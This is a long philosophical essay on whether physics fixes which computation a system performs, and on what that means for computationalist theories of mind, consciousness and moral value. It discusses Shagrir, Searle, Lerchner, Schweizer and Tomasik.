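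Percy doesn't think the trilemma refutes computationalism. He imagines a billion smooth grains of sand on a flat plane with no wind. The grains can form an enormous number of patterns, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so they can't form long chains of causes and effects. A complicated enough computation might therefore be rare even if we accept every reading of every system. But theorists haven't yet specified such a computation. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when broadcast to many specialized parts of the brain. On a minimal interpretation, Percy says, any part whose state affects two other parts in different ways broadcasts information. He ends by suggesting that computationalists could give up discrimination and accept that there are far more minds than we thought.

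### Does only the structure matter?

Computationalists can reply to the example of the first gate that a mind depends only on the structure that relabelling leaves unchanged. AND and OR are then two names for the one computation this gate performs. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, defends a structural view against Shagrir and Sprevak, who argued that we apparently need representation to tell a system's digits apart. The reply also covers the slide rule, because addition and multiplication have the same structure when we read x as 2ˣ.

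*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) discusses the philosopher Doherty's objection to this view. If only structure matters, nothing seems to distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 1. Mathematicians have a similar puzzle about *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1. We can swap them throughout algebra and every equation stays true, yet they are different numbers. The puzzle is less troubling for a physical gate, because 1 volt and 7 volts are plainly different states. A theory of mind needs the two states to differ, but neither has to be the true 1.

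For minds, then, the relabelling reply fully solves the problem with the first gate, but not the problem with the three-range gate. If we built a system from three-range gates alone, we could still use the reply to show that its two readings have the same structure, so any two minds in it would be of the same kind, though perhaps in different states. But in Shagrir's chain of four gates, renaming can turn four ANDs only into four ORs, not into an alternating series. The reply also fails for the gate that is both XOR and OR.

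A structuralist could go further and count only the finest structure, which for the three-range gate is the full table with three values. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute this position to Dewhurst and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo. Scheutz's later, 2001 theory of implementation contains something similar. A physical theory such as circuit theory supplies the grouping of states, and each system has a "characteristic automaton" that captures its whole causal structure under that grouping. But Scheutz also counts a system as implementing any automaton that all implementations of its characteristic automaton implement. The three-range gate therefore still implements both AND and OR.

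We could stipulate that only the characteristic automaton is relevant to minds. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because it implies that you would have no mind if some of your neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. A computationalist could answer that the more detailed automaton might also be sufficient for a mind. This is possible, but it makes minds depend on details that don't affect anything the person does, which functionalists originally hoped to leave out.

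### Can meaning or the environment decide?

Shagrir's own solution is to separate implementation from computation. On his semantic view, the three-range gate implements all the functions that fit it but typically *computes* only one, which is determined by what its voltages represent. This provides a way to choose between groupings as well as between labels.

Shagrir's recent example uses the mirror image of the first gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. The gate helps control a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, a high input means pressure on that side, and a high output means pressure on at least one side. In another, a low input means pressure on that side, and a low output means pressure on both sides. *On Egan's Conception of Computation* argues that the OR function explains the arm's movement in the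 first case and the AND function explains it in the second. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must determine which function explains the movement. Shagrir thinks it is what the voltages represent.

The post is a comment on a book by the philosopher Frances Egan, who regards computational structures as real but treats mental content as a "gloss", a useful way of describing them. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she agrees that outside facts matter but says they are ordinary causal facts about which voltages the gate receives. The gate's own causal organization fixes its response to each voltage. Once we have specified how it behaves under different voltages, she thinks there is nothing left for content to determine. Egan seems to be right about this example, because whether touching a sensor raises or lowers the voltage is a fact about the wiring, and that fact,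 together with the gate's behavior, explains every movement of the arm.

The environment doesn't always determine which computation a system performs, though. Suppose we connect the three-range gate to an arm that stays still when the output is low, moves a little when it is in the middle and moves a lot when it is high. We can count only large movements as "moving", or we can count small ones too, so Shagrir can extend the indeterminacy from the gate to the arm. We could describe the movements physically instead, but if their exact physics matters, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person.

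Piccinini has suggested that the computing parts' interactions with sensors, muscles or a keyboard can determine which computation a system performs. Shagrir replies that if these interactions help determine whether a system has a mind, the automaton alone isn't sufficient for one. If they are part of the automaton, the question of how to group their states comes up again. Piccinini can accept that the automaton alone isn't sufficient, because he wasn't defending computational sufficiency, but a computationalist about minds can't accept this without changing the theory.

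The semantic view raises an equally serious problem for sufficiency, since two systems with the same internal workings could differ mentally if their states represented different things. Percy adds that if representation requires a conscious interpreter, using it to explain consciousness leads to an endless regress. A defender could say that brain states need no interpreter because they represent things through their causal history or biological function, but the simulated person in a closed room would again be a difficult case.

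Williams argues that we can combine structural and semantic accounts, because structural accounts explain implementation and semantic ones explain what a system computes. This division is sensible for engineering and cognitive science, but a computationalist still has to decide which of the two matters for having a mind. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) use the fact that one physical state can realize several formal structures to argue that content can be causally relevant even if computations aren't sensitive to it. This would give content a role in explaining behavior, but it wouldn't restore the claim that computation alone is enough for a mind.

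### Could every reading be real?

The reply closest to Chalmers's position is that a system performs every computation it implements, and has one mind for each computation that is sufficient for a mind. Relabelling adds no minds, because it doesn't change the structure. For the three-range gates, no one has to choose between the two cut-offs because both groupings count, and a large enough system of such gates could have two minds.

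This handles both examples without adding to the theory of implementation, and it preserves computational sufficiency. A pluralist can accept Curtis-Trudel's labelling schemes and add that each scheme that meets an objective standard describes something the system really does. But pluralists must accept that we could talk to a machine for years and learn about only one of its minds, because its speech follows only one reading. They also still need physical restrictions on mappings, or the number of minds will become absurdly large again.

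It isn't clear that anything we have built or studied raises this problem. Fresco and colleagues think indeterminacy gives some support to the idea that one neural structure can serve several cognitive functions, but one mind can have several functions. A second mind in the same brain would require another consistent grouping of the brain's states, and the computation under that grouping would also have to be sufficient for a mind.

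Shagrir's method is hard to apply to ordinary digital circuits. A laptop's low and high voltages are well separated, and a signal is between them only briefly, while switching. Moving the cut-off from 1 volt to 1.5 volts changes none of the settled digits, so the laptop still performs the same computation. We can swap the labels 0 and 1, but getting a second computation by regrouping the voltages would require circuits that regularly settle in the middle range.

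## Does computation depend on an observer, and do rival theories escape the problem?

John Searle would still deny that a laptop computes anything by itself, even though we have little choice about how to group its voltages. He thinks that if nobody assigned a mapping, the machine would have voltages but no computation. This objection is deeper than the complaint that there are too many mappings.

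### Syntax and physics

Searle distinguishes features that are intrinsic to nature from features that are observer-relative. Mass and gravitational attraction would exist even if no people did, but something is a bathtub only because people use it or think of it as one. Searle considers computation observer-relative too. Digital computers manipulate symbols such as 0 and 1 by formal rules, or *syntax*, but no physical test can show that a voltage is a symbol, because it becomes one when someone treats it as one.

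Searle's better-known Chinese room argument, from 1980, tries to show that syntax isn't enough for meaning. In 1990 he argued that physics isn't enough for syntax either. If he is right, scientists can't discover that the brain is a digital computer, only interpret it as one. Since interpreting something requires a mind, Searle thinks computation can't explain how a brain produces one.

Searle's comparison with bathtubs supports his argument less than it seems to. A tub's purpose depends on us, but it would hold 150 liters of water whatever we used it for. Similarly, whether a circuit is for adding may depend on its users, but which of its states lead to which does not. If a symbol must have a meaning or a use, a computationalist can agree with Searle about symbols but deny that an automaton's states have to be symbols. The parity machine, for example, only needs to move between its two states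 in the right way in response to its inputs.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026 Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, developed this idea into an argument about whether consciousness or computation comes first. Its main steps are as follows.

1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping f from its physical states to the computation's abstract states.
2. These abstract states are concepts. People form the concept of red, for example, by experiencing many red things and extracting what these have in common.
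3. At the scale of brains and circuits, physics is continuous and doesn't come divided into a finite set of symbols. Someone has to assign physical states to symbols, which Lerchner calls *alphabetization*.
4. So the mapping f exists only in the mind of an agent who already has experiences, the "mapmaker".
5. Consciousness therefore has to exist before computation and can't result from it.

He says functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. He thinks physics gives rise to consciousness, and conscious agents then form concepts and invent computation by assigning physical tokens to those concepts. In his view, making an algorithm larger or more complex could not reverse this order. He allows that nonliving things could be conscious, but he thinks a conscious machine's experience would come from its physical constitution, not its program.

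Lerchner separates alphabetization from *discretization*, in which a physical system settles into a stable state, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. He accepts that discretization happens without a mapmaker, but he thinks treating the 5 volts as a "1" requires one. He thinks the same is true of analog devices. The hands of a clock move through a continuous range of angles, and one of those angles represents three o'clock only because someone maps it to that time.

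### Concepts and states

The argument depends heavily on the claim that abstract states are concepts. Someone who thinks of the lamp in our first example as in the state Even needs the concept of an even number. But the lamp alternates between its two states when someone presses the button, whether or not anyone has that concept. We also need concepts to describe digestion, but animals were digesting food long before anyone had them.

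Lerchner could answer that digestion is a physical process, whereas "Even" is only a label. This is true of the label, but computationalists are interested in the structure that stays the same when the labels change. Lerchner's own account of discretization provides much of what they need. If a transistor settles into one of two stable states on its own, some of the grouping of its physical states doesn't depend on an observer.

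He considers a reply of this kind when discussing Piccinini's mechanistic account. He grants that mechanisms can have stable states but argues that only someone outside the mechanism can sort them into a particular alphabet. In what he calls the melody paradox, a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. With different decoding keys, we could read the series as a melody, the same melody backward, stock prices, or noise.

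These readings differ more than they seem to. If each note corresponds to exactly one price, changing from notes to prices only renames the states. The backward reading is much harder to get. One of Lerchner's diagrams uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three Gs and an E flat, so the device would go through the voltages v₁, v₁, v₁, v₂. The same notes backward are E flat, G, G, G. To get them, we would have to read v₁ as E flat at the first step and as G at the second, which no function from voltages to notes can do. We could let the mapping change with time, but it would then be as contrived as Putnam's mapping for the rock. Dividing the voltages more finely or coarsely does give a real alternative, as it did with Shagrir's gates, but a computationalist can accept both divisions.

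Lerchner also argues from the physical detail that symbols leave out. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the physical state changes but the computation doesn't, because both voltages count as 1. He infers that the computation's causal dynamics depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics of the machine. This doesn't follow, because a fixed mapping f gives each physical state only one label, so two states can differ computationally only if they differ physically. The mapmaker also isn't what makes the extra tenth of a volt irrelevant. The next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, and would do so even if nobody had labeled them.

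### Does a brain need a mapmaker?

If every computation requires a mapmaker, a brain that computes seems to need one too, perhaps a *homunculus*, a little person who reads its signals. Lerchner denies introducing a homunculus. He says the mapmaker is the whole living organism, which doesn't choose where to divide the continuous world into discrete states because its metabolism filters the environment for it.

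This avoids the homunculus, but it weakens the rest of the argument. If metabolism can divide the world into discrete states without anyone choosing the divisions, we need a reason why a circuit can't. Lerchner's reason is that an organism has experiences and a circuit doesn't, which is the conclusion he set out to prove. He could instead say that experience depends on metabolism or some other physical organization. But then he would need at least part of a theory of consciousness, and he presents not needing a complete one as an advantage of his argument.

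A computationalist denies that the brain needs an outside mapmaker. On this view, neurons affect one another in regular ways, and this activity is a computation that gives rise to experience. People with experiences then form concepts and use some of them to describe laptops. So minds come before *descriptions* of computation, as Lerchner says, but after some of the computations themselves. This order is not circular, so his argument succeeds only if he can show that a computation is nothing more than a description.

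### Why does a gate switch?

A robot's controller moves an arm whether or not anyone reads its states. The controller's behavior can also be evidence about what those states represent. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an agent that learns from rewards stored as four binary digits. It performs an action three times, receives 0011, 0110 and 0111, and continues. On the next three tries it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and from then on avoids the action.

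In two's complement, the rewards are 3, 6 and 7, followed by −1, −5 and −8. If we read the digits as ordinary binary numbers, the later rewards are 15, 11 and 8, and the agent's decision to stop is puzzling. This makes the ordinary reading more complicated, though Tomasik doesn't think it rules that reading out. The evidence comes from how the agent uses the numbers, and it would be the same if nobody were watching.

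Lerchner calls the belief that a body could make a computer conscious the "transduction fallacy". A robot's sensors turn physical forces into voltages, and a converter that engineers have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. An algorithm manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. He accepts that this connects the robot's symbols to the world. But a weather model doesn't become the atmosphere when we connect it to live sensors, and he thinks a robot's model of its surroundings doesn't become an experience of them.

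Some modern robots use a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, without human-readable symbols. Lerchner replies that the robots' chips still work with floating-point numbers, whose format engineers defined in advance. This is true, but it is a fact about the chips' history. An identical chip that had formed by accident would move a robot's arm in the same way.

He has another argument that doesn't depend on history. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not "because it 'hurts'". The machine would go through the same steps even if its symbols referred to nothing, so he concludes that their meaning has no effect. He combines this with causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When people say they are in pain, they move air, so pain must be physical to cause the report.

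But neurons also fire because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can still say that human pain has effects, because he thinks pain consists in the brain's physical dynamics. When these cause a scream, so does the pain. A computationalist can say the same about the physical activity in a chip that realizes a computation. Lerchner objects that the chip would then have to be capable of consciousness because of its material alone, whatever algorithm it ran. This overlooks that loading a new program physically changes the chip, even though the material stays the same. It changes the charges in the memory and therefore what the chip will do next.

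### Hurricanes and calculators

Lerchner points out that a graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis without producing any glucose. Searle had made similar comparisons, and they hold for storms and stomachs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) answers that a simulated calculator is a real calculator. On this view, Searle assumes that consciousness is more like a hurricane than a calculator, which is the point in dispute.

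*From cacophony to hierarchy* restates the question using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: a system's physical implementation, the algorithm it follows, and the function it computes. Let g map each implementation state to an algorithmic state, and let h map each algorithmic state to a function. Both maps are many-to-one. If experience depends only on the algorithm, any two systems in implementation states x and y with g(x) = g(y) have the same experience. If experience depends only on the function, it is enough that h(g(x)) = h(g(y)). If experience depends on biochemistry, neither condition guarantees that the two systems have the same experience. The paper calls the level on which experience depends the "critical level of description".

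This doesn't refute Lerchner, who objects that functionalists beg the question when they say the mind is a special case because it is pure information. But he can't assume that the mind resembles glucose either. The framework also presupposes g, while critics of computationalism doubt that physics determines g. So the framework answers the argument from simulation but not the argument from observer-relativity.

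Lerchner gives another reason to expect experience to depend on physical detail. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a living heart does, and he says patients often have subtle health problems as a result. He thinks we would lose even more by replacing a neuron with a chip that copies only its electrical signals, so he rejects Chalmers's fading qualia argument.

His example shows that we can describe an organ too coarsely. But doctors can discover that a hormone is missing because its absence affects the rest of the body. Suppose a better chip reproduced all of a neuron's effects on other cells, including the chemical ones. If this chip still lacked something essential to experience, the loss would make no difference to the rest of the brain or to anything the person said. That is hard to reconcile with Lerchner's requirement that experience be able to cause our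 reports of it.

### Models and the things they describe

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with Lerchner but find most of his claims in earlier work, including Searle's and Alfred Korzybski's distinction between a map and its territory. They think consciousness depends on self-organizing physical processes that rely on metabolism, though they leave open whether an artificial system could have it. They consider the objection that Lerchner attacks an outdated form of computationalism, and reply that the fallacy persists wherever people treat a computational description of physical reality as constituting that reality.

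A computationalist can agree that no description constitutes a mind but hold that the process it describes does. Bishop and Nasuto then have to show that no such process exists apart from the description. Lerchner's argument about concepts doesn't show this, so they are better off relying on Bishop's older arguments about cups of tea and unused branches.

A dispute in the philosophy of neuroscience suggests another way to make the point. *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accuses Egan of confusing computational models with the systems they describe, which she denies. The example is a standard model of how we see edges, which blurs an image with a bell-shaped filter and then measures how quickly the changes in brightness themselves change. The filter never quite reaches zero, however far from its center, whereas a nerve cell receives signals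 from a limited area. The reply compares this to the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero. Since the model of edge detection also relies on idealizations, the reply denies that anything in the nervous system literally computes the model's function. *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* draws the same line more generally, accepting computational models of the brain as legitimate science but not the claim that neural systems literally perform computations.

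This is a good reason not to read a mathematical formula directly into the brain. It is a weaker objection to computationalism, which doesn't require the brain to match that particular formula. Coarse-graining can also make a computational description exact. A gate's output may vary between 2.9 and 3.1 volts, but if both count as 1, the gate has computed AND exactly. Computationalists still face a difficulty, because nobody knows whether a brain's noisy, continuous activity has a coarse-graining this clean.

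### Neurons carved out of muscle

Critics of computationalism often prefer a theory that goes directly from physics to experience, such as the identity theory. Its traditional example identifies pain with the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that such theories also have a problem with contrived interpretations. He credits the general point to James Blackmon's paper "Searle's Wall". Blackmon holds that a computation requires both a physical system and an interpretation of it, but that many other concepts above the level of basic physics also depend on an interpretation.

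We first have to say what counts as a C-fiber. If only its structure matters, Tomasik says, we can mentally carve that structure out of any chunk of matter, as a sculptor carves a statue from a block. To make the fiber fire, we carve out a slightly different shape at each moment. The identity theorist may add that a C-fiber must contain carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and the other elements of living tissue. But muscle contains these too, and under some contrived mapping its atoms are arranged as a nerve cell.

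The identity theorist can then require the right atoms to be in the right places without any rearrangement. Tomasik thinks contrived interpretations may fail under this definition because it is so close to basic physics. But the definition is also very narrow and could exclude creatures whose nerves differ only slightly from ours.

I would be too quick to conclude that the two theories are equally badly off.

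A C-fiber must conduct signals as well as have the right shape, and a C-fiber-shaped region of marble doesn't conduct any. We can make the marble appear to fire only by picking a new region at each moment, much as Putnam picks a new set of states for each minute of the rock's existence. The identity theorist can exclude these regions by requiring a C-fiber to be one lasting thing that reliably causes the next event. But Chalmers excludes Putnam's rock with a similar requirement, so anyone who relies on this reply should let computationalists use it too.

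Contrived readings also affect psychological concepts that don't mention automata. Tomasik loosely defines "reinforcement" as a process in which a system does X and then does X to a greater degree. A falling ball fits this definition naturally because it speeds up. If the ball hits the ground after five seconds, we can still make it fit by defining X as "falling before five seconds or lying on the ground afterwards" and the degree as the time it has spent on the ground.

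### Are minds like tables?

Tomasik compares the argument against computationalism with an argument that tables can't be defined by their structure, since every large block of matter contains a table's shape. Nobody accepts the argument about tables. Some things are more naturally described as tables than others, and those are the ones we call tables. He thinks we should treat algorithms the same way.

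*Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* reports a similar remark by Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, who asked why vagueness should be a problem for the concept of suffering if it isn't one for the concept of a table. The essay answers that if "suffering" gets its meaning only from its place in our language, the word will lose that meaning when we apply it to simulated brains or video game characters, which are far from the cases in which we learned it.

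When people eat from a flat rock, we can decide whether to call it a table, and nothing about the rock depends on our decision. But when an animal may be in pain, most people think there is already an answer, which our choice of words can't change. Tomasik disagrees, because he doesn't think consciousness is a further property on top of the physical processes, so his comparison is a complete answer only for people who share that view. It is still a problem for realists who identify pain with the activity of neurons, because "neuron" is vague too. As an embryo develops, there is no exact moment at which a cell becomes a neuron.

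Tomasik also doubts that functional and physical theories are sharply distinct. A functional description can include as much detail as we like. If it covers only muscle movements, many systems could satisfy it. If it also covers the brain's weak electromagnetic effects and the particles emitted by its decaying carbon-14 atoms, probably only a biological brain could. At that level of detail, functionalism requires nearly the same things as the identity theory.

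### Quantities that need no carving

An anti-computationalist can respond by identifying experience with something more basic than neurons, such as a pattern in the electromagnetic field. Electric charge doesn't depend on how we divide up matter, and no contrived interpretation gives an electron the charge of a proton. This is the best reason to think physical theories can avoid the problem, and Tomasik's remark about definitions close to basic physics supports it.

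Physicists must still choose how to represent these quantities. The same temperature is 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and even the division between electric and magnetic fields depends on the observer's motion. Someone at rest relative to a charge measures only an electric field, while someone moving past it also measures a magnetic field. But the two observers agree on certain combinations of the electric field E and the magnetic field B, including E² − c²B², where c is the speed of light. A theory that identifies experience with the field can avoid making experience depend on the observer by using only these *invariants*.

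Computationalists can use the same strategy for labels, because renaming an automaton's states doesn't change its structure. They have no equally good answer when different groupings of physical states produce different automata. Physicists aren't free to regroup the values of a field in this way, so basic physics has an advantage. A theory of mind keeps that advantage only if it gets from the field to particular experiences without using coarser concepts.

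Johnson's *symmetry theory of valence* shows how difficult this is. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* describes a more general assumption, called qualia formalism, that a mathematical object can precisely represent any state of experience. The symmetry theory adds that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience.

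An object's symmetry depends on which of its features we count. If we treat four points as a bare set, we can rearrange them in 4! = 24 ways without changing anything. If they are the corners of a square and the distances between them matter, only 8 rearrangements are symmetries. If we stretch the square into a rectangle, 4 remain. So if pleasantness depends on symmetry, two researchers who represented the same brain activity differently could disagree about how pleasant the experience was.

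Johnson can reply that the researchers aren't free to choose, because the object has to match the structure of the experience. This makes valence independent of the observer, but we still need a way to derive the object from the physics of a brain. If that method requires choosing a time scale or averaging over groups of cells, the problem of coarse-graining returns. Johnson's theory would then need a rule for making those choices, just as computationalism needs one for choosing mappings.

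### Which linking law is simpler?

Both kinds of theory need a *linking law*, a rule that says which experiences go with which physical states or computations. Some physicalists argue that their linking law is simpler. They rely on Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction that gives a hypothesis of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A complete hypothesis about what someone will experience includes the laws of physics, a linking law, and the person's location in the world. If two hypotheses differ only in their linking laws, and one law is 100 bits longer, the hypothesis with the longer law starts with a weight about 10³⁰ times smaller.

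A physical law might map a field directly to an experience, whereas a computational law must first derive the computation from the same physics. For a mind running on a laptop, this could involve going from electric charges to logic gates, then to machine code, to floating-point numbers, and finally to the program. If the law has to describe every layer, it will be very long.

But a computational law doesn't have to list the layers. The law could be that a system has a certain experience if it implements a certain computation under *some* acceptable mapping, with "acceptable" defined once for all systems. Whether this law is short depends on the definition, which computationalists haven't agreed on. There may also be no program that could apply the definition in every case. If so, the law wouldn't count as a hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory.

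The physical law may also be longer than it looks. "Pain is the firing of C-fibers" is short, but defining C-fibers in terms of particles and fields would take much longer. If someone's mind moved from neurons to chips and then to another material while the person kept reporting the same feelings, a computational law could cover every stage with one entry. A physical law would need a separate entry for each material, unless the materials shared some relevant physical property or the reports were wrong. Many physicalists would say the reports were wrong, so they wouldn't accept that the computational law explains more cases with fewer entries.

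An experiment probably couldn't settle this. If we changed the material of a brain but preserved its computation, the person would give the same reports as before. A computationalist would take these as evidence that the experience hadn't changed, but a physicalist could say the change had made the reports unreliable. The two sides also disagree about what a linking law has to predict. A computational law leaves something out if experience includes fine details of the field. Otherwise, the physical law uses extra bits to describe details that make no difference.

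Someone who thinks that pain is identical to a physical or computational process can question the whole comparison. No extra law of nature links water to H₂O, because they are the same thing. On this view, the length of a linking law measures how hard it is to translate the word "pain" into physical terms, and a long translation is no more evidence against computationalism than a long physical definition of "table" is evidence against tables.

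## Can computationalism about mind and value survive without a single correct mapping?

Computationalists who can't find a uniquely correct mapping can grant that physics doesn't fully determine the mapping and change what computationalism claims, instead of switching to a theory about nerve fibers or electromagnetic fields. Some give up computational sufficiency. Others give up the idea that there is a further fact about who is conscious, or even the idea that a mind has to be implemented in something physical.

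### Letting the bucket compute

In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain runs. He assumes for the sake of argument that thinking is the manipulation of sentences in an internal language of thought. The triviality argument against this theory has five premises.

1. The bucket is not a mental system.
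2. Implementing the right formal architecture is fundamental to the brain's being a mind.
3. The right architecture is this language of thought.
4. Under the simple mapping account, the bucket implements it too.
5. Anything that implements the right architecture is thereby a mental system.

Together, these premises imply that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts premise 1. Most defenders of computationalism reject premise 4 by adding conditions on implementation. Schweizer rejects premise 5, computational sufficiency, and points out that the other four have no disastrous consequences.

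Schweizer thinks it is strange to look for a sufficient condition for having a mind, given how the rest of science works. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for a mass of rock to be a tectonic plate, nor do biologists for a collection of cells to be a brain. Scientists apply these terms by degree and because the terms are useful. Schweizer sees a continuum of abilities from amoebas through molluscs and birds to humans, with no natural place to draw a line. Searle and his computationalist opponents, by contrast, both assume that having a mind is an intrinsic property, which a thing has or lacks regardless of how we describe it.

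On Schweizer's view, computation is a mathematical tool for explaining what some systems can do, such as hold a conversation or plan a journey. If someone points out that the bucket implements the language of thought under some mapping, Schweizer's reply is "Yes, and so what?", because the bucket can't do any of these things and so there is nothing to explain.

For systems that do have such abilities, he asks for an *explanatory/causal mapping*. It must use the system's real inputs and outputs, so a model of a Coke machine has to be about actual coins and cans, not flasks of vodka that we have decided to call cans. Its intermediate steps must also follow the chain of causes inside the system. This makes the theory testable. If the computation's next state is A, and the mapping pairs A with the neural state C, then the brain's next state should be C. The theory should also predict what the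 person will say.

These conditions resemble the ones that Godfrey-Smith and Piccinini require for implementation itself, but Schweizer treats them as requirements for a good explanation. A clock can also be described as a thermometer, because the motion of its molecules tracks the air temperature, or as a doorstop. We choose the description that suits our purpose. Moving the conditions from implementation to explanation does little harm to cognitive science, but it makes it much harder to infer a mind from a computation, because the choice of mapping now depends on what we are trying to explain.

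Schweizer's version is stricter than some of the science it is meant to support. Researchers say that a group of neurons computes the position of the eyes by integrating their velocity over time. If the eyes turn at 20 degrees per second for 0.3 seconds, for example, they end up 6 degrees from where they started. But the researchers specify only the input and the output, and many different procedures could lead from one to the other. Schweizer argues that without intermediate computational states, this description doesn't satisfy even the simple mapping account.

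Schweizer's position is weakest on consciousness. He treats a mind as a collection of capacities, such as learning a language or playing a game with rules, and his examples don't include feelings. His reply about the bucket works because nobody needs a cognitive theory to explain what a bucket does. But whether a simulated person is in agony is a different question from which description best explains the computer's behavior. If running the right computation isn't sufficient for having a mind, we could know every step of the computation and still be unable to infer that anyone was suffering. Schweizer has therefore saved computationalism as a research program in cognitive science, but not as a theory of who can suffer.

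### Adding up value over every reading

Tomasik wants an answer to that moral question, but he doesn't think the question is factual. On the website Reducing Suffering, he describes a "sentience classifier", a procedure that takes a description of a physical system and returns its emotions and a number for how good or bad they are. The numbers start from our own judgments. He might assign −50 to what happens in someone's brain during a minute of drowning, and −400 to a minute of burning alive. If a classifier trained on many such examples rated drowning as far worse than he had, he might revise his judgment.

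He prefers to look for general kinds of processes, such as memory, planning and avoidance, rather than require an exact match with a human algorithm. It doesn't matter to him what the system's inputs and outputs are made of. He therefore extends some concern to animals and computer programs, and perhaps a little to crude physical processes.

The classifier still has to know which computation a system performs. Tomasik's proposal is to use every interpretation at once:

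value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c).

Here p is the physical system, i is an interpretation, c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under i, and V is that computation's moral value. The sum runs over all interpretations, and the weights w for any one system add up to 1. Simpler, more reliable and more counterfactually robust mappings get more weight.

Tomasik treats robustness, which Chalmers requires, as a matter of degree. He imagines a program with two branches. If London is windy, Santa Claus comes to New York, and if it isn't, the Earth goes around the sun. On a calm day, events match the program. But Santa wouldn't have come if the day had been windy, so Tomasik gives a low weight to the interpretation that these events implement the program. Godfrey-Smith also prefers a gradual distinction between more and less natural implementations, at least among systems with the right inputs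 and outputs.

Suppose a robot can be interpreted in three ways. On the first interpretation it is in distress, on the second it feels nothing, and on the third it is delighted.

| Reading | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.9 | −10 | −9 |
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Delight | 0.01 | +100 | +1 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **−8** |

The robot's condition is bad, though slightly less bad than if we used only the most plausible reading. If we add a contrived reading on which the robot is simulating a huge population in agony, with a value of −10⁹ and a weight of only 10⁻⁶, that reading contributes −1,000. Once we shrink the other weights slightly so that they all still add up to 1, the total is about −1,008, and almost all of it comes from the reading we considered least plausible.

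Weights that fall as 2⁻ᴷ don't prevent this. A mapping to 10¹⁰⁰ suffering people can contain the program for one person and an instruction to repeat it 10¹⁰⁰ times. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵ while the value grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The number in the instruction can be arbitrarily large, so the sum may not be finite unless V has a limit. We could cap V, or limit the mapping's running time as we did for the clock, but the total would then depend on the limit we chose.

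Some of these extreme readings might cancel out. A mapping that ignores the physical system fits every system equally well, so it adds about the same amount to each, and we can disregard it when comparing two actions. This works only if both actions leave the same number of systems. Tomasik defines a physical system as a subset of the universe, and the weights for each system add up to 1, whatever its size. A rock therefore gets one share of weight if we treat it as one system and a thousand if we treat it as a thousand pebbles. A brain, its left half, and the brain together with the skull are also all subsets of the universe, so we would have to avoid counting the same pain many times.

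The weights add up to 1, so the formula gives an average. Suppose a circuit runs two programs, each sufficient for a pain of −10, and the two readings are equally natural. The formula gives −10, but someone who thinks the circuit has two minds would say −20. If one of the programs is sufficient for joy worth +10, the formula gives 0, although on the two-minds view somebody is in pain. Tomasik says his weights are like probabilities in some sense. Averaging is reasonable if we are unsure which one of several readings is right, but much less so if several are right at once.

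### When the simplest computations dominate

Weighting by simplicity favors trivial computations, such as the automaton that only moves from A to B. Tomasik hopes that their V is so small that they don't matter much. But they occur everywhere, while anything as complex as a human mind is extremely rare.

A liter of water, for example, contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. If each molecule counted as a system with a value of −10⁻²⁰, the liter would have a value of about −300,000, compared with −400 for a person burning alive for a minute. For the liter not to outweigh the person, each molecule's value would have to be closer to zero than about −10⁻²³, and closer still to account for all the other water in the world. Tomasik is willing to consider that simple computations dominate. He sees this as support for other arguments that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else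 we care about.

It isn't clear why such values should be negative. Tomasik raises the same difficulty about a cartoon character who gets beaten up. We could imagine that the character is in pain, or that his body works differently from ours and he enjoys injuries, and the moving pixels fit both stories. An automaton that goes from A to B has even less that could count as seeking or avoiding anything. If its value is as likely to be positive as negative, we have no reason to expect the world's molecules to add up to an enormous amount of suffering.

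The problem comes from extending a little concern to anything that slightly resembles a mind, as Tomasik does with his preferred kind of matching. It would remain even if physics determined exactly one computation for each molecule, because a tiny value for each would still add up to a huge total. Tomasik could avoid it by setting V to exactly 0 for any system without something like avoidance or reward. But his example of a falling ball, whose downward motion is loosely "reinforced", shows how easily simple systems can meet such a condition.

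### Minds that aren't in the rock

In *Rescuing Computationalism with Platonism* (2016), a blogger who writes as Disagreeable Me argues that knowing which computations a system performs wouldn't be enough, because we would also need to know when and how many times it performs them. Suppose Searle carries out the program of a mind by hand in his Chinese room, then goes home for the night. If the mind stops existing while he sleeps, it should also stop whenever he pauses to pick up a pen. If a partner repeats each calculation to check for errors, there might be one mind or two. The partner could also do the checking at night, or a thousand years later. The blogger doubts that any fact settles these questions.

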